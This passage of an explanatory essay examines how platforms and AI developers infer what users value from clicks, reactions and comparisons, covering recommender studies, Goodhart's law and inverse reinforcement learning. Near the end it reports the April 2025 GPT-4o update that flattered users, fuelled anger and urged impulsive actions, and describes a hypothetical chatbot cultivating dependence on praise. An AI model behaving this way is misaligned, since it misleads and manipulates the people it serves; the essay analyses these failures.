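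If users value none of the random items and click on 24% of them, they must click on 24% of unvalued items. Half of the chosen items are valued, so if users click on 30% of the chosen items, they must click on 36% of the valued ones. Half of 24%, or 12%, of the chosen items are therefore clicked but unvalued, and dividing 0.96% by 12% gives the correct press rate of 8%. The assumption about random items makes little difference here. If users valued 10% of them, the probability that a clicked item in the chosen set is valued would be 0.63 instead of 0.6.

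The researchers call this a rough heuristic and warn that training an algorithm on clicks may increase clicks without increasing value. The warning matters in the example because the estimate for a click now comes entirely from the comparison, not the button. If the algorithm learned to choose more tempting items and the click rate rose to 40%, while users still valued half of what they saw, the estimate for a click would rise from 0.6 to 0.7. The platform would then treat clicks as stronger evidence of value because its algorithm had become better at provoking them.

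### The Twitter test

Milli, Belli and Hardt tested the method on notifications that Twitter's algorithms sent to millions of users, such as news that several friends had liked a tweet. They used three days of data and fitted three versions of the network. The table shows the estimated probability that a user values a tweet, given each behaviour. The researchers treated negative values as zero.

| Behaviour | No arrows between behaviours | Arrows only where one behaviour requires another | Full network |
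|---|---|---|---|
| Opting out of notifications | −99.74 | −0.93 | −0.07 |
| Clicking in the notifications tab | −1.19 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watching a video | −0.48 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replying | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Liking | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweeting | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Lingering for over 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.99 |

In the full network, retweets are better evidence of value than replies, and replies are better than clicks, as the researchers expected. The network also picked up differences that would be hard to write into a formula by hand. A long session implied a value of 0.91 if the user opened the app from the notification, but 0.64 if she clicked the notification while already in the app and might have stayed anyway.

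This agreement with expectations is weaker evidence than it looks. In the second version of the network, most behaviours counted against value, and the researchers added the arrows to the button after investigating why. They had therefore used the test to improve the model before it passed. Some of the estimates are also doubtful. Lingering for 20 seconds scores higher than retweeting, although people linger over things that upset them. Replying gets 0.93, although the paper mentions that people reply in anger, and someone who is enjoying an argument has no reason to press "See less often".

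The paper lists five kinds of evidence that a measurement is valid, taken from the standard handbook on educational and psychological testing:

- Content: whether the recorded behaviours are rich enough to capture value. Clicks alone would not be.
- Cognitive processes: whether people act for the reasons the model assumes. People like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation, so a like would be a poor anchor.
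- Internal structure: whether the behaviours relate to value and to each other as theory predicts.
- Relations with other variables: whether the estimate predicts something outside the model, such as survey answers.
- Consequences: whether users complain or leave once the platform ranks by the estimate.

The researchers tested only internal structure. They reported no engagement figures because a measure of value should differ from engagement. The study shows that the method works at scale and produces a mostly sensible order, but not that it measures what users value.

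### Why choosing an anchor is a psychological claim

The method can fail badly on tempting content. Suppose that users click on 20% of the videos they see about celebrity quarrels, and both click and press on 0.12%. With a press rate of 4%, the platform would infer that 3% of the videos were clicked but not valued, so a click on one implies value with probability 0.85. Because an ordinary click implies value with probability only 0.6, the platform would promote the quarrel videos.

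But people may seldom press "See less often" on something that tempts them, even if they would rather not have watched it. If they press it on only 1% of the quarrel videos that they click on but don't value, then they clicked on 12% of the videos without valuing them, and the right figure is 0.4. The logs fit both answers. They also fit a press rate of 0.6%, which would mean that users valued none of the quarrel videos they clicked on.

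All three formal assumptions could still hold for quarrels alone. The mistake is to use a press rate from other content. Fitting a separate model to quarrels would not fix this, because the platform would have to assume what share of the quarrels users value, which is what it is trying to find out.

Press rates could differ simply because few people use such buttons. An average of 4% might come from 5% of users who press the button on 80% of the items they don't value, while everyone else never presses it. If those users mostly avoid quarrel videos, and so make up only 1.25% of the people who click on quarrel videos they don't value, the press rate for those videos will be 1%.

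A platform that uses "See less often" as an anchor assumes that people who don't value something are equally likely to say so, whatever drew them to it. Other measures could test this assumption. The most direct is a survey, which *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes as a more accurate guide to satisfaction than behaviour. The platform could collect 1,000 clicks on gardening videos and 1,000 on quarrel videos, all on videos that users said weren't worth their time, and count how often users pressed "See less often". If the press rate were 4% for both, it would expect about 40 presses for each, but if the rate for quarrel videos were 1%, it would expect only about 10 for those. That difference is too large to be chance, and the platform could then use a separate rate for each kind of content.

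Advance choices offer a check that doesn't depend on users' opinions of what they have just watched. The platform could ask people on Monday which kinds of video they would leave out of Friday's feed, then see how often they press the button when those videos appear. It could also look at people who have kept a time limit on the app for months. If they often go over the limit while watching quarrel videos but never press the button on one, the button fails to record something they care about.

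### Later models of latent value

Users ignore most of what they see, so ignoring something doesn't mean they dislike it. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, therefore used three user states: satisfied, indifferent and dissatisfied. When they tried two states on data from a real service, the system sometimes maximised obviously negative reactions.

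Their method uses a user's reaction to estimate which item she saw. If ten items were equally likely and her reaction raises the probability of one of them above 20%, the researchers conclude that she wasn't indifferent. They set the threshold at twice the original 10% because they assume that more than half of all reactions are indifferent. A reaction that common can at most double the probability of any one item. The method also needs some reactions that are definitely negative to distinguish satisfaction from dissatisfaction.

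The researchers assume that users give these negative reactions to a random selection of the items they dislike, and that each user expresses satisfaction and dissatisfaction in the same way for all content. The quarrel videos would violate both assumptions. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to tasks with several steps, and reports that the extended version accurately recovered the true rewards in synthetic and real-world data. Those tests compared the estimates with known rewards, which a platform doesn't have.

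The closest successor to the Twitter study comes from Google. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) estimates three latent scores for each video on YouTube Shorts: how much of the video the user watches, how actively she responds, and whether her response is positive or negative (valence).

The model first predicts each behaviour from the video's length, the user's usual habits and the circumstances of the session. The latent scores then account for what these factors don't explain. Suppose that viewers similar to a particular user finish 80% of ten-second videos and 20% of two-minute videos. If the model predicts a 90% chance that she will finish a particular short video, her odds rise from 4 to 9, a factor of 2.25. If it predicts a 40% chance for a particular long video, her odds rise from 1/4 to 2/3, a factor of 2.67. The prediction for the long video therefore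 indicates stronger interest, although she is less likely to finish it.

The mathematics of latent variables doesn't determine which end of the valence scale is good, so survey answers and negative actions are used to set the direction. They are a looser kind of anchor, because the researchers need to know only whether each one indicates positive or negative valence, not how often people use it. The ranking formula leaves out the score for active response, since a tendency to respond is evidence of preference only when the response is positive. In the Twitter network, by contrast, a reply counted as strong evidence of value.

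In randomised trials on YouTube Shorts, the model raised one of the platform's main measures of viewer enjoyment by 2.67% without harming the other measures the team monitored. These trials provide the evidence about consequences that the Twitter study lacked, although they rely on the company's own definition of enjoyment. The researchers also trained the model from scratch three times, and each time the videos that users liked and those that drew negative feedback were 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations apart on valence. This shows that the model is stable, but it is weaker evidence of its validity, because the model had learned from those same reactions.

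Correcting for video length and habits doesn't remove the effect of temptation. If users watch quarrel videos for longer than other videos of the same length, the quarrel videos get a higher consumption score, which Chang and colleagues use in the ranking.

### Weighting frequent signals against faithful ones

Weighted sums remain common because engineers can see what each weight does and adjust it. Milli, Pierson and Garg derive a formula for the balance that Kleinberg and colleagues suggest between frequent, biased measures and rarer, less biased ones. In their model, a platform must decide which of two items to rank first. A behaviour is value-faithful to the extent that the user does it more with the item she values more. It is noisy if the platform predicts it badly, often because it is rare. The best weight for each behaviour is proportional to:

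value-faithfulness ÷ variance of the prediction error

Suppose predicted likes average 3 points higher for the better item, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 3 points. Predicted clicks average only 1 point higher, with a typical error of 1 point. The formula gives clicks a weight of 1/1 and likes a weight of 3/9, so clicks get three times the weight of likes even though likes are three times as faithful. The middle column of the table shows how often each set of weights puts the better item first.

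| Weights | Ordinary pair of items | Pair in which the worse item is tempting |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 76% | 24% |
| Likes only | 76% | 76% |
| Clicks 1, likes 3 (by faithfulness) | 78% | 73% |
| Clicks 3, likes 1 (by the formula) | 84% | 50% |

In the last column, the worse item is tempting enough to get 1 point more predicted clicks than the better one. The formula's weights are then right 50% of the time. With ten times as much data, they would be right 99.9% of the time for ordinary pairs, but still 50% for tempting ones. The formula corrects for noise but assumes that a behaviour's average bias is known and the same for every pair. A platform that knew which content was tempting could use different weights for it.

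Milli, Pierson and Garg tested the formula on about 70 million links shared on Facebook, using the "love" reaction as a simplified anchor. They measured each reaction's value-faithfulness by its correlation with "love", calculated weights from one month's data and used them to rank the next month's links. The formula gave the most weight to "love" and "wow". It produced more user value than either weights based on faithfulness alone or Facebook's actual weights, which at the time counted every emoji reaction as five likes. According to internal evidence at Facebook, the high weight on the angry emoji had led to more misinformation and toxicity.

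The researchers defined value by the same correlations with "love", so the gain in value is not an independent result. Those correlations may also reflect popularity, since a link that many people see tends to get more reactions of every kind, including angry ones. The formula's top links also contained less misinformation and came from better sources, which is external evidence of their quality but not of whether users wanted them.

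### When a signal becomes a target

A measure that tracks value well can stop doing so once a platform optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a platform has 1,000 posts, 900 ordinary and 100 clickbait. The ordinary posts have click rates spread evenly between 0 and 30%, and each has a value equal to its click rate, so a post with a 20% click rate has a value of 20. The clickbait posts all have a click rate of 40% and a value of 0. Across all posts, clicks and value have a positive correlation of about 0.32. If the platform shows the 500 posts with the most clicks, their average value is about 18.7, compared with 13.5 for all 1,000. If it shows only the top 100, the average value falls to 0 because those posts are all clickbait.

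*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes such cases formally. It defines the goal as the proxy plus a discrepancy, and examines how the goal changes among items whose proxy score exceeds a rising threshold. In the best case, the proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum. In the "strong" case, the goal falls to its minimum, as with the clickbait. A platform therefore can't rely on a correlation measured across ordinary posts. It needs to survey users about the posts at the very top of the ranking.

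An evaluation of the combined estimate should also examine different kinds of users and content separately. *PROXIMA* (2026) presents a way to score how reliable a proxy is in online experiments, including whether it gets the direction of an effect wrong for particular groups of users. If a proxy works well overall but fails for some groups, that may be an early sign of Goodhart's law.

Content producers respond to the ranking too. Milli, Pierson and Garg model two producers who can each pay to increase clicks or likes without improving their content. In equilibrium both make the same effort, so the efforts cancel out and the weights that are best for users don't change, although the producers have wasted their money. They note that this would no longer hold if the effort changed the quality of the content. Leaked Facebook documents suggest that the ranking can change what producers make.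 They report that European political parties felt a change in the algorithm had forced them to be more negative and had led them into more extreme policy positions. *CHASE* (2026) studies this problem with outside agents that rewrite content for a fixed ranking system. The content, and therefore what a click on it means, can change even though the formula stays the same.

Users' responses can become training data even when a platform is trying to reduce use. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a randomised trial on a large short-video platform, which promoted videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for several weeks after it ended. The researchers' explanation is that the platform had been showing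 some users too little celebrity content, and that their responses to the reminders led the algorithm to show them more.

Luo and colleagues describe this as the system correcting a mistaken belief about users' true preferences. But the same figures would appear if tired people found celebrity videos hard to stop watching at three in the morning. As in the Pinterest trials, all the outcomes are behavioural, so they can't distinguish the two explanations.

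### Users who act with the algorithm in mind

Users also change their behaviour when they think an algorithm is learning from it. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 750 people, who listened to songs on a custom-built music player. People who read that the algorithm mainly paid attention to likes and dislikes used them 1.9 times as often as people who read that it mainly considered listening time. Half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, and they behaved differently from those who didn't, which makes it less likely that people were just trying to please the researchers.

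Nearly half of the participants said they did similar things on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked so that they wouldn't get too much of it, much like the music fan in Shirali's model. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes users who choose ordinary actions to shape their feeds, based on their own theories of how the algorithm works. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations to keep the system from shifting their opinions.

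Strategic use can also damage an anchor. In the first example, suppose users start to press "See less often" on 1% of the items they value, because they like the topic but are getting too much of it. They still press it on 4% of the items they don't value. The platform assumes that all the presses are on unvalued items, so it calculates a press rate of 5% for those. Its estimate for a click falls only slightly, from 0.6 to 0.56, but the estimate for a retweet falls from 0.9 to 0.74. The retweet estimate falls more because most retweeted items are valued, so a larger share of the presses on them are strategic.

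Some users engage with content, or avoid it, to influence other people's feeds. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had done this. The paper also simulated a campaign like those on TikTok to support marginalised authors, using data from Goodreads, a site where people list and rate books. In the simulation, 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books added a niche book to their shelves. Recommendations for readers with niche tastes improved significantly, and the system's overall accuracy hardly changed.

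In Fedorova and colleagues' theoretical model, a successful campaign also benefits a platform that maximises engagement, because people interact more. Such a platform has little reason to discourage campaigns, even though they make each participant's record a worse guide to her own taste. The model measures what a person wants only by her own interest in each item. Someone who shelves a book she doesn't plan to read, so that others will find it, may be acting on a deliberate preference about what other people see, which the model doesn't count.

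A platform can measure how much its signals depend on what users believe about the ranking. It could tell one random group truthfully how the ranking uses the "See less often" button, tell another group nothing, and compare how often each group presses it on items that users later say in a survey they valued. If the informed group presses it on more of those items, the platform can't assume that a press means the user didn't value the item, and it should use the survey to estimate the share of strategic presses.

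## How AI systems learn preferences from choices and ratings

Ranking formulas score posts or videos one at a time, but an assistant that plans a journey or drafts a report has to work out what someone is trying to achieve over a series of actions. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

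A system that has learned that a driver dislikes motorways can plan a route for her in another town, where a system that copied her turns would get lost, though copying is simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add that engineers often prefer to learn the reward behind a person's behaviour when they want the system to outperform that person.

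The earliest algorithms looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. People make mistakes, though, so most later work assumes "noisy rationality", in which people usually take the better action but sometimes slip. The chance of taking an action is proportional to:

e^(βQ)

Here Q is the total reward the person can expect from taking the action and continuing from there. The constant β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she approaches perfect rationality.

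Suppose the coast road is worth 1 more to a driver than the motorway. With β = 1 she takes it 73% of the time, and with β = 3 she takes it 95% of the time. A driver with β = 1 who values the coast road 3 more than the motorway also takes it 95% of the time. A driver's choices therefore reveal only the product of β and the difference in value, although response times can sometimes separate the two.

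### Training on comparisons

Developers often train chatbots on comparisons. People read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, gives each answer a score r and assumes that:

chance of preferring A = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is noisy rationality with two options and β set to 1. Developers use it to train a reward model, a neural network that scores any answer. They adjust the network until the choices people made are as probable as possible under the formula. Then they train the chatbot to produce answers the reward model scores highly.

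The formula makes strong assumptions about psychology. It gives each answer a single score, so if people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they must prefer A to C 88% of the time. The usual version also assumes that everyone shares the same scores. If people choose A over B 70% of the time, the model scores A 0.85 higher than B, whether each person is slightly unsure or 70% of people always want A and the rest always want B. A chatbot trained on those scores would learn to give everybody A.

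The most important assumption for inferring preferences is that nothing except value pulls people's choices in one direction. If a frank answer is worth 1 more to a user than a flattering one, but flattery adds 1.5 to an answer's appeal while she is reading it, she will pick the flattering answer 62% of the time. The reward model will then score the flattering answer 0.5 higher, and more comparisons would not correct the error.

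### How people read each other's choices

There is some evidence that people use a similar rule when they work out what others like. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested this with 47 choices that imaginary people had made between bags of sweets. The chosen bag always contained a sweet called X. The researchers asked students to rank the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked X.

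One paper's model extends the Bradley-Terry formula to any number of options and values a bag of sweets as the sum of the values of the sweets in it. The model starts with an estimate of how much people like each sweet and updates it after a choice. In one of the paper's worked examples, every sweet is worth either 1 or 2, with a 40% chance of 2, so each sweet is worth 1.40 on average before anyone chooses.

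| Chosen bag | Bags passed up | Expected value of X afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A and X | B and X | 1.40 |
| A and X | B | 1.45 |
| X | A | 1.51 |
| X | A, and a separate bag of B | 1.56 |

The first choice reveals nothing about X because both bags contain it. Taking two sweets instead of one reveals little, since most people would do that anyway. Taking X alone over two other bags reveals the most of these four. The choice that students ranked highest of all 47 was taking a single X and leaving a bag of four other sweets.

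The researchers again used written scenarios, which involved sweets for 43 of the 85 students and electric shocks for the other 42. In the shock version, students judged how well each person in the scenarios seemed to tolerate shock X. The researchers left out five students with unusual rankings, then compared the average ranking with the model's. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, was 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks. Students agreed with each other less about shocks.

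A simpler rule ranked each choice by how likely someone would be to make it if X were her favourite. It did badly, with a correlation of −0.51 with the students' order for sweets. The rule gives a high rank to taking the only bag on offer, which someone is certain to do whether she likes X or not. A second rule, which counted only how surprising each choice was, reached 0.74. The students seem to have considered both how well a liking for X would explain the choice and how likely the choice was without it.

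In *Evaluating computational models of preference learning*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2011) had already found the same approach better supported than one that combines features of a choice, such as the number of options, without modelling how people decide. In another experiment in the 2017 paper, participants did not expect others to choose perfectly.

These experiments show how people infer preferences, but not whether they infer them correctly. The stories left out cases where a choice may not reflect a preference, such as a character tempted by a sweet she wishes she could resist. The results are still useful to platforms because they show how much of the evidence lies in the options that someone turned down. A click log loses that evidence if it doesn't record what else was on the screen.

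### Why behaviour cannot identify both goals and biases

To infer reward from behaviour, a system needs a model of how people turn what they want into what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann call this model a planner. It takes a reward function R and produces behaviour, and it includes all of a person's skill, mistakes and biases. The system observes only the behaviour, so it has to infer both the planner and the reward.

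Their main example of the difficulty uses two opposite planners. Let p be a perfectly rational planner, which always takes the action with the most reward, and let −p be a perfectly anti-rational one, which always takes the action with the least. An agent that uses p with reward R behaves exactly like an agent that uses −p with reward −R, because the best action under R is the worst action under −R. An observer therefore couldn't tell which agent is getting everything it wants and which is getting nothing it wants.

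The same is true of less extreme cases. Suppose a user watches a video about a celebrity quarrel every night instead of going to bed. At least four accounts fit:

| How she chooses | Value to her of watching, compared with sleeping |
|---|---|
| She takes the better option | +1 |
| She takes the worse option | −1 |
| She watches whatever it is worth | 0 |
| She halves tomorrow's costs (pleasure 3, tiredness 4) | −1 |

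In the last account, the pleasure of 3 outweighs a tiredness that feels like 2, so she watches, although the tiredness costs her 4.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even if an observer knows what a person would do in every possible situation, any reward function still fits that behaviour if the planner, the process that turns rewards into actions, is chosen to match. Watching the person in more situations therefore can't settle which reward function they have, though it often helps with a rational person because each new situation rules out some reward functions. Whatever a system does without further assumptions, the person might have a reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible.

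Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. That doesn't help with the pair of opposites, because changing p and R to −p and −R adds only a couple of minus signs to the program. The measure even favours absurd accounts, such as one in which a person does what she does and values nothing, because that account is hardly longer than a description of her behaviour.

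A realistic account would have to be longer because human biases are so detailed. In one experiment, people's bids for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account would have to include that difference. The claim that realistic accounts are longer is a conjecture, because the proofs show that absurd accounts are among the simplest but not that every sensible account is more complicated.

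The paper also has an example from poker. Alice holds three kings and two tens, counting the cards on the table. Bob can beat her only if he has the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet, and her call fits two goals that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, have judged from his confidence that he will win, and want to flatter him by letting him win.

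If Alice were a computer program, a programmer could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if the variables meant what their names suggested. If Alice is human, her friends could watch how she plays when she knows Bob's cards. If she folds winning hands even then, she probably doesn't want the money, assuming she is trying to get what she wants.

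### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions an observer must add "normative" because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which goals are likely. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and often agree on them.

The least controversial assumption is that people are better than chance at getting what they want. This rules out users who systematically choose against their own preferences, which was already implausible. It doesn't help a platform tell whether a user watches quarrel videos because they enjoy them or because they give too little weight to being tired the next day, and these two explanations call for opposite recommendations.

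A second assumption is that people make the same mistakes when their goals are unknown as when their goals are known. Chess players want to win, so researchers can measure how many moves ahead they look, and might use that figure elsewhere. But someone who plans carefully at chess may not plan her evenings that way. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases rather than assume them. According to *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), this had very limited benefit over assuming noisy rationality, which Shah's team attributed to their neural network being unreliable.

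A third option is to trust people's judgements about which of their own or other people's actions are mistakes, but these judgements vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite Slovic and Tversky, who found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

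Psychologists can justify some of the assumptions a system needs. They can measure how far people's choices shift when a reward is immediate, as the snack experiment in Amsterdam did, but measurement can't show that the shift is an error. The user has the best claim to decide that, since the evenings are hers. Even if an engineer leaves the question open, a system that treats all choices as noisily rational assumes that the only errors are random noise.

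### Writing biases into the model

Several researchers have built biases into the planner so that the algorithm can allow for them. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) combines false beliefs with hyperbolic discounting, a form of present bias in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. A larger k means more impatience. With k = 1 and steps of one day, someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

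In their simulations, a person walks through a small grid of streets to find lunch. Each restaurant has a value on arrival and another value one step later. Suppose that a doughnut is worth 10 at first and −6 afterwards, for a total of 4, while a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 4 and then 6, for a total of 10. The doughnut shop is three steps away and the café is two steps past it. With k = 1, the discounted values are:

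| Where she is | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| At the doughnut shop | 7.0 | 2.8 |

A woman sets off for a café but passes a doughnut shop on the way and buys a doughnut instead. Evans and colleagues call her "naive" because she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. A "sophisticated" person with the same tastes would foresee it and take a longer route that avoids the shop. An ordinary algorithm would treat either route as a random mistake, since no one who simply wanted a doughnut or the café would go that way.

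The algorithm calculates the probability of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and noise, given the walk. In one test, the data showed the same person eating doughnuts twice and reaching the café once, by the longer route. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version that did not allow for present bias inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54% said she preferred the café. With so few people, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the true split could easily be even. The result still counts against the idea that people simply infer a preference for whatever someone chooses most often, because nearly everyone would then have said doughnuts.

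When people knew nothing about the walker's tastes, they usually gave explanations other than temptation. Some thought he hadn't known that there was a closer doughnut shop, or had been heading for a noodle bar and found it closed. The algorithm also ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation in these cases. Agreement with people's judgments is a weak test of the algorithm, though, because those people could be wrong too. The researchers say that finding a better standard is a priority.

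Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, uses two reward functions instead of one. System 1 gets 1 from a doughnut and 0 from a kale smoothie. System 2 gets −1 from the doughnut, which breaks a diet, and 1 from the smoothie. System 2 makes the choice, but has to pay a cost in self-control for going against System 1:

value of an action = r₂ − ψ × (System 1's best possible reward − r₁)

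Here r₁ and r₂ are the two systems' rewards from the action, and ψ measures how hard self-control is. The doughnut is worth −1 and the smoothie 1 − ψ, so the person drinks the smoothie only if ψ is at most 2. If she is choosing for tomorrow and System 1 discounts the future more heavily than System 2, self-control is easier. With the discount factors in Peysakhovich's simulations, 0.6 for System 1 and 0.99 for System 2, the limit on ψ rises to 3.3. Someone with ψ = 3 would therefore eat a doughnut today but order a smoothie for tomorrow.

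Peysakhovich put such people on a grid with one doughnut and one smoothie. They walked around the doughnut to reach the smoothie, but ate the doughnut if they started near it. An ordinary algorithm, which assumed a single reward function, inferred that they liked doughnuts. An assistant acting on that inference would offer a doughnut to someone who would otherwise have had nothing, and make her worse off by System 2's standard.

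An algorithm that used the right two-system model recovered both sets of tastes. The model has two versions, which differ in whether System 1 expects System 2 to resist temptation later. One version still got the order of preferences right when applied to data from the other, but the reverse combination gave the wrong answer. Peysakhovich considers it an open question which version is closer to real people.

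Peysakhovich counts it as an advantage that an analyst can use the model to tell clearly whether a change helps someone, whereas with hyperbolic discounting the analyst has to choose between the wishes of the person's earlier and later selves. But this is possible only because Peysakhovich assumes that System 2's reward is the person's true utility. That is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it may be a good one, but the simulations can't support it because they assume it.

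### When irrationality helps

Chan and colleagues found that biases can make a person's preferences easier to infer if the observer knows what the biases are. For example, a perfectly rational person who prefers tea to coffee always chooses tea, whether she likes it slightly more or far more. A noisily rational person chooses tea more often the more she prefers it, so after enough choices an observer can tell how strong her preference is.

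The researchers tested this with simulated people whose planning was flawed in ways such as being short-sighted, being too optimistic, or overestimating their control over chance events. In 20 small, randomly generated worlds, every type of bias except a distorted view of gains and losses had some strength at which the observer learned more than it could from a rational person.

Their driving simulation shows how this happens. The observer had to work out which of four sets of goals a driver had, including how much she cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whichever goals she had. After watching her, the observer typically gave the right set a probability of 25%, which is no better than guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. Watching this driver raised the probability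 to 50%.

The observer inferred preferences poorly when it assumed the wrong bias. When it treated systematically biased people as noisily rational, meaning rational apart from random mistakes, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because she hasn't noticed a large one farther off. The observer would then infer that she values the small reward nearly as much as the large one.

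An approximate model of the bias often worked better than assuming noisy rationality. Observers who knew that people were short-sighted did better even when they had the degree or exact form of the short-sightedness wrong. This is useful because psychologists seldom know a bias's exact size. Chan and colleagues caution that an observer still needs a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. All of the people were simulated, because nobody knows a real person's true reward function and can check the results against it.

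### What the thumbs recorded

In April 2025, a change in the feedback OpenAI used for training showed what can happen when people approve of responses that aren't good for them. On 24 and 25 April, the company released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company had decided that something was wrong, and it began restoring the previous version the next day.

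OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like them. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small change in weights can lead training to favour flattery. Suppose that a flattering answer scores 1 point below a frank one on the main signal and 2 points above it on predicted thumbs ratings. If thumbs ratings have 20% of the weight, the flattering answer is 0.4 points behind overall. If they have 40%, it is 0.2 points ahead, and training will push the chatbot towards flattery in similar conversations.

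A thumbs-up records that someone approved of an answer soon after reading it, but not whether they approved because it was right, because it agreed with them or because it was kind. It also records no alternative, so a user who likes a flattering answer has not turned down a frank one. The students in the 47-choice experiment treated a choice without alternatives as the weakest evidence of all. A thumbs-down is easier to interpret, and OpenAI says it usually means that something went wrong.

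OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. But OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so the trial relied on much the same evidence as the training. Kleinberg and colleagues' robot umpire would pass its tests for the same reason. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage and released the model because users had responded well.

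OpenAI's account is good evidence that approval in a trial can be misleading, since the company had a strong incentive to conclude otherwise. It is weaker evidence about the role of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI calls its assessment early and says only that user feedback can "sometimes favor more agreeable responses". It gives no figures for how much more often people approved of flattering answers, and the same update included several other changes.

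Some users may also have wanted what they got. A person who has just lost her job may want comfort more than advice, and still be glad a year later that she was comforted. OpenAI acknowledges that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, one default personality can't suit everyone. The reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can't represent these differences between users.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a further risk in systems that learn from people they can influence. A company may show manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the sales that people love the product. Suppose a chatbot can either serve a user's existing goals, which is worth 10 to her, or make her dependent on praise, which it can supply without limit. If it assigns a 5% probability that praise is what she really wants, making the second option worth 100, and a 95% probability that this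 option is worth only 8, the option's expected value is 12.6. A system that maximised its estimate of her reward would therefore make her dependent on praise.

### Ratings given later

OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. When an answer has consequences, a later rating should be a better guide than an immediate one. Someone who asks whether her savings are enough to open a café can judge the reply's tone at once, but will not know for months whether the advice was good.

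To measure how much the delay matters, a company could randomly assign users to receive frank or flattering answers, then ask half of each group for a rating immediately and the other half after three months. The immediate and later ratings should come from different people, because someone who has already approved of an answer may stand by it. If users rate flattering answers higher than frank ones immediately but lower after three months, the difference between the two results shows how much immediate ratings overstate the value of flattery.

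Later ratings reflect luck as well as the quality of the advice. If six in ten people who follow a sound plan succeed, the other four may blame the plan. This matters less when a company averages over thousands of users, but it makes a single rating unreliable. Many users will not reply after three months, and many will never learn whether an answer was wrong. For example, a person whose chatbot praised a bad poem may keep thinking the poem is good.

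What people write next in a conversation is another source of feedback, and it doesn't require them to press a button. Someone who rephrases a question probably didn't get what they needed. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user, Amy, who asks ChatGPT whether the discussion section of her paper is nuanced enough. ChatGPT sends back a new draft, and she replies that she would rather stick to refining the old one because the new one is "too pretentious".

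Amy's reply explains what was wrong, which a thumbs-down would not. But a follow-up message can mislead in the same way as a rating. If a flattering answer had pleased her, she would have thanked the chatbot, and an algorithm that counted thanks as success would have learned to flatter her.

### From behaviour to motives

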